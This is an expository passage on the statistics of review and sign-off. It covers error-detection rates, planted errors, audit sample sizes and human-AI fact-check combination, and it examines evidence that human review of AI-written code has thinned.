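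Real errors are rarely independent, which can change the answer in either direction. Suppose the reviewer is careful half the time, catching 90% of errors, and hurried the other half, catching 50%. She still catches 70% on average, but her chance of finding all five rises to 31%, and her chance of finding none rises from 0.2% to 1.6%. Errors can also be linked. If the same wrong accident figure appears in five tables, finding it once may lead her to all five.

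A clean report is less likely when some errors are harder to catch than others, even if the average catch rate stays the same. If she has a 0.85 chance of catching each of four slips but only a 0.1 chance of noticing that the inspected plants were volunteers, her average is again 0.7. She now finds all five errors only 5% of the time, and she misses the most important one 90% of the time. The manager should therefore ask for a separate verdict on each main conclusion, because a single signature gives the same assurance about the sampling as about the spelling.

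### Whether her confidence adds anything

When a reviewer approves a section and adds that she is "very sure", the manager learns something extra only if she says so more often when she is right than when she is wrong. The programmers who judged assertions misjudged the faulty ones far more often than the correct ones but were about equally confident about both, so their confidence gave little warning of mistakes. Suppose two other reviewers have each approved 200 sections, and someone has since found out which were correct.

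| Stated confidence | Reviewer one: correct approvals | Reviewer two: correct approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Very sure | 102 of 120 (85%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| Fairly sure | 68 of 80 (85%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All approvals | 170 of 200 (85%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The manager can ignore reviewer one's confidence. Reviewer two's tells him which sections to recheck.

To find out which kind of reviewer he has, the manager needs to record each verdict and the reviewer's confidence in it before anyone knows whether it was right, then have somebody thoroughly recheck a random sample of approvals. Waiting for complaints would bias the score, because errors that nobody noticed would count as correct approvals. Rechecking about 35 approvals at each confidence level would give him an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as reviewer two's. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between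 90% and 80% correct, he would need about 200 at each level.

A reviewer's confidence can help someone choose which of her approvals to check, even if it is badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues grouped an AI model's answers by its stated confidence, checked random answers from every group, and weighted each group by its size. In simulations with GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, estimates of its accuracy from 200 checks were typically off by 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more checks. They were typically off by 4.6 points when every group got the same number, because most answers were in a few large groups. The same should apply to a reviewer who is very sure of nearly everything, since checking only the sections she doubts would leave most of her approvals unexamined.

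### Estimating misses from planted errors

The manager can also plant errors in a draft to estimate how many real ones the reviewer missed. Suppose he adds 20 errors and she finds 12 of them, along with nine real ones. She found 60% of the planted errors. If she also found 60% of the real ones, the draft had 9/0.6, or 15, real errors, and she missed six.

Even if planted and real errors are equally hard to find, the estimate is rough. With only 20 planted errors, a 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so she could have missed between about 3 and 14 real errors.

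Planted errors may also be too easy to find. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reviews experience with the method since Mills, a software engineer, described it in 1972. It reports that people tend to plant simple faults and may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. The method has successfully estimated how many easy errors remain but has failed with difficult ones. If the reviewer finds only 40% of real errors, her nine imply 22 or 23 in total, so she missed 13 or 14.

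It helps to estimate missed errors separately for each kind of error. Suppose a reader found nine of ten planted slips and three of ten planted faults in reasoning, along with six real slips and three real faults in reasoning. At those rates, the text contained about seven real slips and ten real faults in reasoning, so she probably missed one slip and seven faults in reasoning. Pooling the two kinds would have given an estimate of six missed errors, without showing that most were probably faults in reasoning.

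The best errors to plant are probably ones that past reviewers missed. Someone other than the reviewer should plant them, keep a list, and remove them all before publication.

The overlap between reviewers' lists of errors also gives an estimate of the total number, and it avoids the problem of artificial errors. But *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, more than most reports will have.

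### Auditing when errors are rare

Auditing real work by thoroughly rechecking a random sample of approved sections also avoids artificial errors, but it takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If a proportion p of the sections is faulty, the chance that n random sections contain no faulty one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this formula to calculate how many audits a company would need. The first three rows of the table are theirs, and the same formula gives the other two.

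| Share of work that is faulty | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a fault | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Good review therefore increases the number of audits needed to find a fault. In the earlier example, 20% of the sections are faulty before review, and 11 audits give a 90% chance of finding a fault. After the better reviewer has approved them, fewer than 3% are faulty, and the same chance requires about 85 audits. These figures also assume that the auditor catches every fault. If 5% of the work is faulty, an auditor who catches 70% of faults would need 65 audits instead of 45.

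A clean audit is weaker evidence than it sounds. After 45 clean audits, the manager can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6.4% of the sections are faulty. He would need about 300 clean audits to be equally confident that fewer than 1% are faulty.

Measuring a reviewer's false approval rate takes even more work, because only faulty sections count towards it. If 2% of sections are faulty before review, an auditor would have to recheck 1,000 to find about 20, whereas planting 20 errors takes an afternoon. It therefore makes sense to measure the reviewer with planted errors, and to use a smaller audit of real work to look for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

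In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) derives a similar limit for testing whether an AI model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When the sample size multiplied by the error rate is below about one, no method can reliably detect a mismatch. Wang did not study human reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a sample that probably contains no errors can't be used to test whether a reviewer would have noticed one.

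### Combining human and AI verdicts

An AI system can check far more sections than a person can, and it may miss different errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how best to combine human and AI judgments of whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers were factually accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, ran it 50 times on each sentence, and took its most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

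The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who were not fact-checking specialists, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The researchers kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The combination was right about 89.3% of all the sentences, slightly better than the AI alone.

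This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were hard for the AI. The gain may be slightly overestimated, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold partly because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences.

Different groups of raters also saw different parts of the AI's work. Showing raters only its search results and selected quotations raised their individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters.

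Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, and overall they showed no significant gain. Showing raters opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" avoided this over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right.

The combined accuracy rose to 91.3% with a majority vote of raters who saw only the evidence. Some of this increase may come from practice, because these raters worked later than the unassisted ones and many had probably done the task before. In a later round, unassisted raters averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority vote with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Whoever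 sets up such a system should therefore keep testing whether the assistance still helps.

The combined system also made about three-quarters of its errors in sentences that no person had checked, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The AI misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences left to it, and people with evidence misjudged about 43 of the 280 they judged. If the factory manager sends his reviewer only the sections an AI is unsure of, he should add a random sample of the others.

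### What happens in practice with AI-written code

Software companies record who approves each change to their code, which makes them a good place to study sign-offs under pressure. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

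Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Total volume had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
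| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests had a human approval without any comment, both before and after. A silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully and had nothing to add or just clicked a button.

Even so, the share of pull requests that developers merged changed little, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. The researchers also found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden, large increase in obvious, serious faults, because developers would probably have noticed many of them and reverted the changes.

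Flat merge and revert rates are weak evidence that quality held up. A merge records that a person or a program accepted the change, so the merge rate could stay flat while quality fell if reviewers became less strict. A revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it, so faults can increase without raising the revert rate.

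Suppose that 1,000 changes used to include 40 faulty ones, and developers noticed and reverted half of those. Now 2,000 changes include 160 faulty ones, and developers notice and revert a quarter. The revert rate is 2% in both cases, but the number of faulty changes left in the program has risen from 20 to 120. The study doesn't show that this happened, but the flat revert rate doesn't rule it out. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, doubling the number of changes would double the number of faulty ones.

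Another of the company's figures is harder to interpret. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues had no data linking fixes to the faults they repaired, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old problems or new ones that AI had introduced. They conclude they can't rule out harm to quality.

Code review in open-source projects also seems to have become less thorough. Bodkin and colleagues compared AI-related projects in early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that human comments per line of code had fallen by more than half, both for changes with traces of AI use and for those without. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, as they had before, so counting reviews alone would not have revealed the drop in comments. This drop suggests that reviewers paid less attention but doesn't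 prove it, because the code may have needed less discussion.

Scientists often work without any reviewer. In a 2025 survey, mostly at American universities, researchers described one task for which they had used an AI tool to write code and how they had decided that the result was acceptable. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) classified 506 of these accounts in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. Researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts and reading it in 19.4%. They mentioned a set of automated tests in only 2.8% and asking a colleague in 2.0%. About half of the accounts described just one kind of check, though the researchers may have done more than they wrote down.

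Running code shows only that it doesn't crash. A program that averages the accident rates of 12 factories will run equally well whether or not the factories volunteered to take part, which could bias the average. The respondents' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it.

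### The case for relying on sign-off

A defender of sign-offs could fairly object that nobody relies on one reader's impression alone. A professional reviewer has search tools and automated tests, colleagues check the same work, and she knows her name is on the sign-off. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. They also cite research in which software with more participation in code review had fewer defects after release. Besides serving as evidence, a signature establishes who must answer questions and put things right.

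Much of this is correct, and the calculations support it when the layers catch different faults. In the example of 1,000 sections, suppose automated tests remove 120 of the 200 faulty ones without rejecting any correct ones. Then 91% of the remaining sections are correct before anyone reads them. If the weak reviewer still accepts 51% of the faulty ones, 94% of the sections she approves are correct. Among sections approved by two better reviewers with independent misses, the figure would be nearly 99.9%.

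But tests tend to remove the faults that are easiest to find, which a reviewer would often have found too. If she accepts three-quarters of the faulty sections that survive the tests, her approval adds nothing to the 91%. The tests may also be AI-written and unread. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in open-source projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of the AI agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The paper suggests that projects skip review where they think the risk is low. That is reasonable for any single test but a poor basis for trusting the tests as a whole. Using another AI model as the judge has a similar weakness. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model and a judge model on one set of questions. Calibrating the judge would have needed fewer human checks than auditing the answers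 directly in only six of those pairings.

Accountability makes people try harder, but effort won't help a reviewer find a sampling fault if she has never thought about sampling. Accountability can also turn a signature into a way of assigning blame. Bodkin and colleagues discuss what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system she could not understand or control. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to answer at short notice and without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. No company has yet tried this, and people might cram for the questions. The questions would also test only people's understanding of the work, which could still contain errors.

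The best case for sign-off therefore rests on the checks behind it. The manager could measure those checks together by planting errors before the tests and reviews and counting how many survive them all. He could also ask the reviewer to list, next to her signature, what she checked and what she left to others. If she writes that she assumed the statistician had looked at the sample, and the statistician writes that he assumed she had, neither signature covers the sample.

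How much checking is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a further recheck of a section would find 70% of any remaining faults. After the weak reviewer's approval, 15% of sections are faulty, so the recheck is worth doing if a missed fault would cost more than about ten times as much as the recheck. After the better reviewer's approval, the fault would have to cost more than about 50 times as much. A wrong figure in an appendix may not cost that much, but an error in the conclusion on page 31 could cost far more if it leads the company to cancel safety inspections.
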